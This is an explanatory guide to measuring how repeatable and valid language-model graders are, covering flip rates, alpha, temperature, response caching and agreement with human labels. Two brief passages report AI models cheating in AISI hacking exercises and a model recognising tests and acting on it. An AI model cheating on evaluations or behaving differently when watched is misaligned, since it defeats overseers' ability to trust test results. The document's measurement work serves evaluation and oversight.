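# How reliable are language models as graders? Measuring repeatability, validity and the number of repeats needed

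## What a model grader is, and why to treat it as a measuring instrument

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. The term covers the model together with its prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the score. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". They use graders because many outputs, such as travel essays, medical advice or long records of what an AI agent did on a computer, have no single correct string that a program could match. People can rate such outputs, but human rating is slow and expensive.

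*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, which took its present form that year. It introduced two sources of human judgments to test graders against. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a clear winner, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. The paper's headline claim of "over 80% agreement" is based on this count. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the replies were counted as ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

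### From an answer to a score

Zheng and colleagues discuss a question about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The correct total is $280, but one assistant answered $115 and another answered $295.

In pairwise grading, a program pastes the question and both answers into a prompt template and labels the answers A and B. The template also contains the rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. The 2023 template lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Its instructions are to disregard the order, length and names of the answers, write a short explanation, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie, in a fixed format. The program sends this prompt to the model with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A parser, usually a few lines of code,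 then finds the letter in the model's reply and passes it on for scoring.

For the bookshop question, GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, wrote that they add up to $295, and returned B. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question without the two answers, it gave the correct total, $280. The score is only the letter B, so it looks the same as a B based on correct arithmetic.

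In pointwise grading, the grader receives one answer at a time and returns a score, for example from 1 to 10, or a pass or fail. Either format can include a reference answer. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows quickly as systems are added, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Pointwise grading avoids this, but a coarse scale can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise results when the grader changes. The two formats can also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models grade pairs of strong answers to 29 questions, 50 times in each format. The average pointwise scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one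 grader and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, and neither grader scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. The same graders still picked winners in pairwise mode, where a verdict records which answer was better but not by how much.

Yagubyan also formally defines the procedure. A grading trial takes a question q, answers r_A and r_B, a prompt template p and settings θ, and returns a verdict, which is A, B or tie in pairwise mode and a number in pointwise mode. The verdict is random because the five inputs fix a distribution over verdicts, and a single call draws once from it.

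The code that runs before and after the model call can also add errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat the whole chain as one measurement pipeline, from item selection through the model, prompt and decoding settings to the parser and the rule that combines verdicts. They found a fault in their own pipeline, in an experiment where two graders debated before a final verdict. The code recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for A and did not save the raw replies. Accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 after the debate, but they do not attribute the gain to the debate because they cannot tell how many of the recorded votes were parsing failures.

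### What graders decide today

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, splits pointwise grading into many small decisions. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin, fears needles and low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. A grader checks the tested model's reply against criteria specific to that conversation, and the criteria the reply meets determine its score. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 was the grader at release, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors matched each other's.

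In safety testing, the grader often reads a transcript of an agent's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with rules about what is out of bounds, and a grader labels each transcript, and each action in it, for cheating. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI staff revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it misses. Because the grader may miss some cases, AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds.

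Developers also rely on graders in their safety reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A grader scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model recognised a test and acted on that recognition, and 43% scored 6 or higher, against 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The cut-off makes these percentages sensitive to the grader. If a new version of the grader scored all the 5s as 6s, the percentage would rise with no change in the model under test.

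### A scale can repeat a wrong weight perfectly

Suppose a bag of flour weighs exactly 1,000 grams, and a kitchen scale shows 1,080 grams ten times out of ten. The scale's repeatability, meaning how closely its readings of the same input agree, is perfect, but every reading is 80 grams too high. Another scale gives readings scattered between 950 and 1,050 grams that average 1,000. Repeated weighing reveals this scatter, and averaging reduces it. Repeated weighing can't reveal the first scale's error unless the object's true weight is already known. For a model grader, the equivalent of the known weight is a gold label, a reference verdict that usually comes from people.

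Reliability is a related quantity with a stricter definition. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored:

reliability = V_true / (V_true + V_error)

Here V_true is the variance of the true values and V_error is the variance of the measurement error. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects true quality differences and 30% is error (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, 2026). The paper accepts graders above that value, following a convention from psychological testing.

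Reliability is the share of the variance in measurements that comes from true differences between the things measured, so it depends on how much those things differ. If a scale's error has a standard deviation of 20 grams, its reliability is above 0.999 for parcels whose true weights have a standard deviation of 1,000 grams, but only 0.5 for bags of flour whose true weights have a standard deviation of 20 grams. Similarly, a grader that easily separates a strong model from a weak one may be of little use for comparing two versions of the same model.

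*LLJ Cards* (2026), following measurement theory, defines a grader as valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to the concept it is supposed to assess. High reliability does not establish validity. The constant 80-gram error adds nothing to the variance, so the reliability formula cannot detect it. A grader that consistently rewards long answers is worse, because the formula counts stable differences in length as differences in quality. For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* warns that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias.

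*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders that keep their verdict after a harmless edit also change it when an edit calls for a change. Seven graders had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, some changing only the style and others the substance, for instance by widening a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With each grader's cut-off set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. Chen and colleagues compare a grader that never changes its verdict to a thermometer welded to one reading, and they prove that steadiness under harmless edits places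 no upper or lower limit on sensitivity to edits that matter.

It is still sensible to test repeatability first, because the test needs no human labels and a grader whose verdicts are mostly noise cannot agree well with any standard. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* follows this order, comparing a grader with people only after the grader has passed the consistency checks.

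### Four sources of error in one comparison

Suppose a team compares two systems, X and Y, on 100 questions. Each system answers every question once, and a pointwise grader marks each answer once as pass or fail. X passes 62 and Y passes 70. Both systems pass on 54 questions, only Y passes on 16, only X passes on 8, and neither passes on 22. The team wants to report that Y is better by eight percentage points.

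Some of that gap could be luck even with a perfect grader. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models with 50 and 52 correct answers out of 100. Across different sets of equally good questions, each count would vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so a difference of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better. The counts of X and Y have nearly the same uncertainty. The grader adds its own error, which Yagubyan divides into four layers.

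**Random variation within a grader.** A grader can return different verdicts when given the same answer and prompt more than once. On Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the most common one. In the example, some of the 24 questions that separate X from Y may do so only because of a verdict that would change on a second call.

**Consistent bias** is error that recurs in every repeat. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders, and each time it chose the first and explained that it was more detailed. Pointwise grading avoids this order bias but can still favour longer answers. If Y writes longer answers and the grader rewards length, some or all of the eight points may come from length, and further repeats would only make the team more confident in them.

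A model grader's results can depend on its prompt and settings. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested graders on records of models calling software tools. Changing the structure of the prompt moved the result by more than 5 percentage points for one combination of grader and answering model, while varying the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 moved a grader's result by at most 0.6 points. The size of the prompt's effect varied between combinations, and on hard queries its direction did too. The 0.6-point figure is a difference between averages over 3,771 records, so it is weak evidence about single items, where verdicts can flip in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

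**Disagreement between graders.** *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran one grader ten times and compared three different graders. Scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across the ten runs and 0.100 to 0.221 across the three graders, depending on the metric. *WorldCast* (2026), a test of image generation, had three graders score the same outputs. One gave higher scores and another gave lower ones, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. A grader that raises the scores of X and Y equally doesn't change the gap between them, but one that favors only Y's style does.

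Averaging more verdicts from the same grader reduces the random variation and leaves the other three errors where they were.

### Three things called a seed

A seed is the number that starts a random process, but the word is also used for one independent run of that process. A phrase like "averaged over three seeds" can refer to any of three steps in an evaluation, and the claim it supports depends on which step was repeated.

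Grading is the easiest step to repeat. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, ran the same outputs through its grader three times and found that the scores varied little compared with the gaps between models. This is evidence about the grader's random variation on those outputs, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the models answered again.

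To find that out, the systems have to generate new answers. *WorldCast* did this three times on 320 cases, with standard deviations of at most 0.53 points for overall scores and up to 2.7 for single categories. Each new output was also graded anew, so these figures combine variation in the outputs with variation in the grading. Separating the two requires grading each output several times. Results that are stable across rounds of generation can still depend on the choice of grader. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found limited variation over five rounds of generation, but changing the grader reversed the order of two models.

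The most expensive step to repeat is training the model under test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times on the same data with the same parameters, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A result can therefore be statistically significant within one training run and still disappear when the model is retrained. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding training data appeared to improve the result by 0.010, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.020 that excluded zero. The effect disappeared when the team retrained with three new seeds, because the interval had accounted only for chance in the choice of test items.

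| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The grader gives stable verdicts on these answers | The grading of the same answers |
| This version of Y beats this version of X on these 100 questions | The generation of answers, with each new answer graded |
| This version of Y beats this version of X on questions of this kind | The generation of answers, on a larger sample of questions |
| The training method behind Y beats the one behind X | The training, with new answers and new grading for each trained model |

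*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the grading three times and, in a separate experiment, the training three times, and reports a standard deviation for each.

A single training run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, accepts one run for quantities such as processing speed, where repeated measurements on the same model bound the error, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) supports that caution. It found that results varied more between training seeds than with any change of data or recipe it tested.

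Whether training seeds matter when comparing X and Y depends on what the team wants to know. They do not matter to a customer choosing between two finished products, who will use those exact models. But if Y is X with a new training method, the eight-point difference comes from one training run of each, and grading the same 200 answers again cannot show what another run would have scored.

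## Grading the same answers again: how far a grader agrees with itself

Grading the same 200 answers again shows how much of the eight-point gap between X and Y could come from random variation in the grader's scores. This measures only repeatability, and a grader with a consistent bias can still be perfectly repeatable.

### Running the test

1. Save the answers and write out the full text of every grading prompt once, including the order of the answers, the rubric and any reference answer. The answers should come from the evaluation itself, because a grader can be steady on clear cases and erratic on close ones.
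2. Fix the model version, the temperature and all other settings at the values that the real evaluation will use.
3. Turn off response caching.
4. Send each prompt several times, each time as a separate call.
5. For every call, record the raw reply, the verdict, the model version, the time, a hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if any character of the prompt changes) and the response identifier, a code that the provider attaches to each reply.
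6. Before calculating anything, check that no response identifier occurs twice, and count the empty and unreadable replies.

Steps 3 and 6 guard against response caching, which is easy to miss. A response cache stores each reply and returns the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again, so the grader never runs a second time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine graders score the answers of up to 59 systems, three times each. The calls went through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to model providers, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, so the estimated random variation was zero. Anand discovered the cache through the response identifiers, and warns that graders will appear perfectly consistent in any repeatability study run through a gateway that caches responses. Prompt caching can stay on, because it reuses the computation for the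 opening of a prompt but still generates a new reply.

Anand also found that some reasoning models returned empty replies when used as graders. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the limit on reply length left room only for a score. If the code turns each empty reply into a default verdict, as the parser in Yang and colleagues' debate experiment did with unreadable replies, the repeats will agree and the grader will look more repeatable than it is.

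Measuring a grader's noise takes at least two runs, because a single run can't distinguish a random error from the grade the model usually gives that answer. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in overall agreement, so they settled on three. But three runs are too few to identify the individual items that a model grades inconsistently. If a grader returns A for an item 80% of the time, three runs will all agree in 52% of tests, compared with only 11% for ten runs.

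### Flip rate, intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

For verdicts such as A, B or tie, the simplest statistic is the flip rate, the share of repeats that differ from the item's most common verdict:

f = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of repeats)

If 50 repeats give 39 As, 9 Bs and 2 ties, the flip rate is 1 − 39/50, or 22%.

The flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree, because either run may be the unusual one. Suppose that only two verdicts are possible. The runs disagree if the first gives the common verdict and the second the rare one, with probability (1 − f)f, or if the reverse happens, with probability f(1 − f). Together that makes

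chance that two runs disagree = 2f(1 − f)

An item with a flip rate of 10% will therefore get different verdicts in two runs 18% of the time. If ties are possible, the chance can be higher, because two runs can both give uncommon verdicts that differ from each other.

Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% and concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change if the evaluation ran again. The per-question flip rates in the same paper imply that at least 18% would change. The formula has to be applied to each question before averaging. Putting the mean of 13.6% into it directly gives 23.5%, which would be right only if every question had the same flip rate.

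Flip rates from few repeats also come out too low, because the "most common verdict" is whichever one happened to come up most in those repeats. A grader that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would have a true flip rate of 50%, but its measured rate would average 44% over 50 repeats, 38% over 10 and 25% over 3. The share of pairs of runs that disagree doesn't have this bias, so it is better for small tests.

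For pointwise scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between items, and V_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same item. The formula has the same form as the one for reliability, but it includes only the error that changes from one repeat to the next. Yagubyan found values of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are modest partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little real variation for the graders to detect.

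The standard deviation of the repeated scores depends less on the mix of items and is easier to use. In Yagubyan's data it was 0.60 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two single scores is about 1.7 points, so a score of 9 is very weak evidence that an answer is better than one that scored 8.

Krippendorff's alpha works for both verdicts and scores, and it corrects for agreement by chance:

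alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of repeats of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average between random pairs of verdicts from the whole data set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For pass or fail verdicts, every disagreement counts equally. For a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher can choose a version in which a three-point difference counts more than a one-point difference.

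Suppose a grader marks 100 answers twice and changes its verdict on ten of them. If half of all its verdicts are passes, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.80. If 90% are passes, chance disagreement is 18% and alpha is 0.44. If 95% are passes, alpha is just below zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this last case to explain why they don't rely on raw agreement, since 90% agreement sounds high but is slightly worse than chance here. But a reader who sees only an alpha of 0.44 can't tell that nine verdicts in ten stayed the same, so it helps to have both numbers. By convention, researchers treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as acceptable.

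### Most items are steady and a few are close to chance

In Yagubyan's experiment, two older OpenAI models compared each of the 29 closely matched pairs 50 times at a temperature of 1. The pairs covered ten task categories. The mean flip rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with 95% intervals from about 8% to 20%.

Few items had flip rates close to these means, and the medians were only 4% and 6%. According to the per-question tables, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 of the 29 items, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14. (The paper's summary table gives 8 and 10.) But each grader also had eight items with flip rates above 20%, and the highest rates were 46% and 56%. A rate can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict, so on that item the most common verdict came up in fewer than half of the repeats.

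Both graders were consistent on knowledge questions and roleplay, with flip rates below 5%, but much less consistent on coding, at 39% and 22%. Most categories had only two to four items, so this is only tentative evidence about which tasks cause trouble. The two graders were also inconsistent on different items. On one maths question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% and GPT-4.1-mini had a rate of zero, so a list of "unstable questions" made with one grader may not apply to another.

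Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers each time, though, so the 13.6% flip rate mixes order effects with random variation. A grader that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of zero with the order fixed, but with the order randomised it would choose each answer about half the time and appear to be guessing. With the order fixed, the flip rate averaged over the two possible orders could only be the same or lower. The tables make it hard to tell how much of the flipping comes from order, because the paper uses the letter A both for the answer in first position and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini.

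An earlier study, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), did keep the order fixed. It had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times, changing only the seed. It measured agreement with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychological testing that reaches 1 when the repeats agree perfectly. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega was between 0.42 and 0.80. These values are not comparable with an alpha or a flip rate, because omega is meant for numerical scores and the letters A to E have no natural order.

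The differences in omega between tasks are more informative than the values themselves. Every grader had a lower omega on a reading test where all five answers were usually correct than on a set of hard reasoning puzzles where the answers were mostly wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best of several good answers, which fits the high flip rates on Yagubyan's closely matched pairs. When the same graders only had to mark answers right or wrong against a reference answer, omega rose to about 0.99. The models are now outdated, but choosing between near-equal answers is still harder for a grader than checking a known fact.

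Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three larger open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, the grader decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The table also gives balanced accuracy on SummaC, the average of the grader's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

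| Grader | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Balanced accuracy, single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Balanced accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 79.2 |

No grader reached an alpha of 0.80 on either task. Qwen3, the steadiest, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed with themselves well on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. Alpha falls when most scores are the same, which may explain some of that gap.

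### Temperature zero reduces the variation without always removing it

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns every possible next token a number z, and at temperature T it picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a grader replies with either A or B, and z is 0.4 higher for A. It then picks A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 83% of the time at 0.25. At temperature zero it takes the token with the highest z, so the verdict is always A.

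If the grader writes an explanation first, temperature affects every word of it, and the effect on the verdict is harder to predict. In Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 on the reasoning puzzles raised omega from 0.72 to 0.80 for one model and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.66 for another. At temperature 0, omega was exactly 1 for all three models. They ran the models on their own two graphics processors, but graders that run on a provider's servers have been less predictable.

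Yagubyan repeated the pairwise comparisons ten times at temperature zero. The mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 items and reached a flip rate of 50% on one. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from the provider's computers. The order of the answers may also be a cause, since the paper describes no change to the random ordering and a grader that favours one position would keep flipping at any temperature. These figures slightly exaggerate the fall, because ten repeats give lower flip rates than 50.

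Scores still vary between runs in pointwise grading, where the order of answers is not a factor. *MÖVE* repeated its grading ten times with GPT-4o Mini, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, and got varying scores. The paper notes in a footnote that OpenAI's service does not guarantee identical replies even with these settings.

The most recent such test is in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Three models graded 15 law essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Each model graded every essay three times at temperature zero, with a different seed each time. Scores ran from 0 to 10 in half points, and the prompt included the official grading rules and a reference answer.

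| Grader | Alpha over three runs | Average standard deviation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 points |

All three are far steadier than the open models in the previous table, but the conditions were also easier. The graders had detailed rules and a model answer, and the essays ranged from very weak to excellent, which raises alpha. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for one essay had a standard deviation of 1.16 points. Fifteen essays are too few to rank the three models with confidence. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also graded the essays with newer models, including Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, but only once. Because the three models in the table differ from one another, a team that uses a newer grader should measure its repeatability directly.

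The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With about 16 digits of precision, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost when the computer adds it to a number that large. A language model adds many numbers to produce each token. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if the two highest-ranked tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on the changed text. A grader that writes a long explanation before its verdict has many points where this can happen.

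Routing can add further differences, because the provider may send two identical requests to different types of hardware, or to copies of the model that store its numbers with different precision. For this reason, Anand's panel of graders included one model twice, through two different providers. Setting a seed does not prevent any of these differences, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, and at temperature zero there is no random choice.

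**Close verdicts at temperature zero.** A grader that gives the same verdict every time at temperature zero may still have been close to choosing the other answer. In the example with the letters, temperature zero turns a 60% preference into a unanimous verdict, and it would do the same with a 51% preference. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". Repeats at a higher temperature show which verdicts were close, and a majority vote can combine the repeats into one verdict.

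Haldar and Hockenmaier go further and conclude that turning off sampling makes graders less accurate, but their figures support this only weakly. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points compared with the average single run, and none of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same grader.

### Why averages can hold while verdicts change

In the comparison of X and Y, suppose that the grader has a flip rate of 5% on each of the 200 answers. Two complete rounds of grading would then disagree on 9.5% of the answers, or 19 of them. Some verdicts change from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so their effects on the two pass rates largely cancel. The gap between X and Y would vary from round to round with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1 percentage points. Y would still stay ahead in nearly every round, though the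 size of its lead would change noticeably. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the standard deviation would fall to about one point, but 9.5% of the verdicts would still change.

The SummaC results follow this pattern. Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.33, so its verdicts on individual summaries often changed between runs, but its balanced accuracy varied by only about two points.

In *MÖVE*, repeated scores of a single output had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over 200 outputs was much steadier, with 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. Independent errors should produce roughly that width, since they would give a standard error of 0.05/√200, or 0.0035, and an interval about 0.014 wide. But the averages may still not be steady enough to rank close competitors, because the benchmark's 39 models have question-answering scores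 from 0.49 to 0.70, which puts neighbours in the ranking less than 0.006 apart on average. The benchmark's developers advise users to read the ranking as broad tiers.

Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in *MIRRORBENCH*, a benchmark for simulated users, even though the text was generated again for each run. They had three models play the user in conversations with an assistant, and had Claude 4 Sonnet grade from 0 to 1 how closely each simulated user resembled the real one. They ran the whole process five times on one data set and three times on each of three others. The standard deviation of the average score across runs was at most 0.016 for all 12 combinations of model and data set. The ranking was also stable, except for two models whose scores were only 0.004 apart on one data set.

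These figures include variation in the conversations as well as in the grading, which makes the stability more impressive. However, five of the 12 standard deviations are 0.000, which would be surprising if the conversations were newly generated but could result from a response cache. The other seven, from 0.001 to 0.016, are better evidence that the averages are stable.

Unstable verdicts matter more when each verdict is used on its own, for example to decide whether a particular transcript shows cheating or whether a particular answer goes into a training set. A leaderboard uses only the averages, where errors in individual verdicts can offset each other.

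Errors also cancel only if they are independent of one another. If the provider replaces the model halfway through an evaluation, many verdicts may shift in the same direction, and adding more questions will not correct the average. The recorded model version and time of each call can reveal such a change afterwards.

### Comparing graders with people

The usual comparison between model graders and people doesn't show which are more consistent with themselves. Yagubyan compares the graders' 86% agreement with their own majority verdicts to the 81% agreement between human experts on MT-Bench. The 86% describes one grader over many runs, whereas the 81% describes different people who each judged once and who can disagree because they hold different views, even if each of them is perfectly consistent.

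The Thai bar examination shows how such a disagreement can arise. On three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, one examiner gave 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. The strict examiner treated all three answers alike, which suggests a settled reading of the rules rather than carelessness. To find out how consistent each examiner was, Akarajaradwong and colleagues would have had to ask them to mark the same essays again, preferably after they had forgotten their first marks. Model graders are easier to test this way because separate calls share no memory unless the software supplies it.

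Researchers in essay grading, physical therapy and medical diagnosis routinely report how well a person agrees with their own earlier judgments. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such data in existing benchmarks for generated text and recommend collecting it. They expect human self-consistency to set an upper limit on what one can reasonably ask of a model grader.

Anand's results contradict that expectation. Tested with the same design, model graders agreed with themselves more than human experts did, and far more than crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Human self-consistency is a useful point of comparison, but models can exceed it. It also affects how to interpret a grader's agreement with human labels. If the people who wrote the labels would change some of them on a second reading, even an excellent grader will disagree with some of those labels.

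## Checking the grader against human labels

Suppose people now read the 200 answers from X and Y, and find 60 good and 40 bad from each system. The grader passed 58 of the good answers from each, plus 4 of X's bad answers and 12 of Y's, which gives the pass rates of 62% and 70%. The grader agrees with people on 90% of the answers, but Y's whole eight-point lead comes from the grader's mistakes, which repeating the grading would not reveal.

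### Collecting the labels

1. Draw items at random from the population that the grader will score, including answers from every system in the comparison.
2. Have at least three people label each item independently, using the grader's rubric.
3. Hide the grader's verdict, the name of the system and the other people's labels.
4. Finish the grader's prompt before the check, and leave out any items that helped to improve it.
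5. Count the grader's errors on good answers and on bad answers separately, for each system, and give each error rate an interval.

A grader can look more accurate than it is when it is tested on cases that were easy to collect. AISI used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating its grader misses. If people mostly find the obvious cases, the grader will miss a larger share of the other cases than AISI estimated.

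Simulations in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) support the advice to use several labels per item. Decisions to allow or suppress an item based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change tested.

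### Two error rates

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it rejects. In the opening example, the grader's sensitivity is 97% for both systems, but its specificity is 90% for X and 70% for Y, a difference that a single agreement figure hides.

It can also hide a failure to detect something rare. Suppose that people label 200 medical answers and find a dangerous error in ten of them:

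| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 186 | 4 | 190 |
| People fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The grader agrees with people on 190 of the 200 answers (95%), but a grader that passed everything would score the same. It passes 186 of the 190 safe answers (98% sensitivity) but rejects only 4 of the 10 dangerous ones (40% specificity).

An exact binomial calculation gives 95% intervals of 95% to 99% for sensitivity and 12% to 74% for specificity. The 200 labels therefore show how the grader treats good answers much more precisely than how it treats bad ones. Even a sample with no errors leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed graders 102 pairs of identical answers, and in their main study no grader preferred either copy. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the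 rate of such false preferences is still 2.9%.

To estimate specificity to within about ten points, the team needs roughly 100 bad answers. If 5% of answers are bad, that means labelling 2,000 at random. The team can label fewer by sampling a larger share of the answers that the grader failed and then weighting the results. Suppose the grader failed 400 answers out of 10,000, and people label 200 of those and 400 of the 9,600 that passed. Each labelled fail then stands for 2 answers and each labelled pass for 24. The weights are essential because the raw error rates in such a sample depend on the sampling plan as much as on the grader. Since each labelled pass has such a large weight, a few bad answers among them can change the estimate a lot.

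### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Let p_o be the share of items on which the grader and people agree. Suppose that the grader passes a share g of the answers and people pass a share h. If the grader gave out its verdicts at random but at the same rate, both would pass an answer with probability gh, and both would fail it with probability (1 − g)(1 − h). The expected agreement is therefore

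p_e = gh + (1 − g)(1 − h)

With more than two labels, p_e is the sum of one such product for each label. Perfect agreement is 1, so the most that a grader can gain over chance is 1 − p_e. Kappa is the share of this possible gain that the grader achieves:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the medical example, g is 0.96 and h is 0.95, so p_e is 0.912 + 0.002, or 0.914. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.914)/0.086, or 0.42. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

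Kappa reveals the problem, but the two error rates are still needed because kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, also depends on how common bad answers are. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the answers are bad and 0.43 when 5% are. Conventional names for ranges of kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are not adjusted for this difference.

Rearranging the formula gives a useful check on published figures:

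p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

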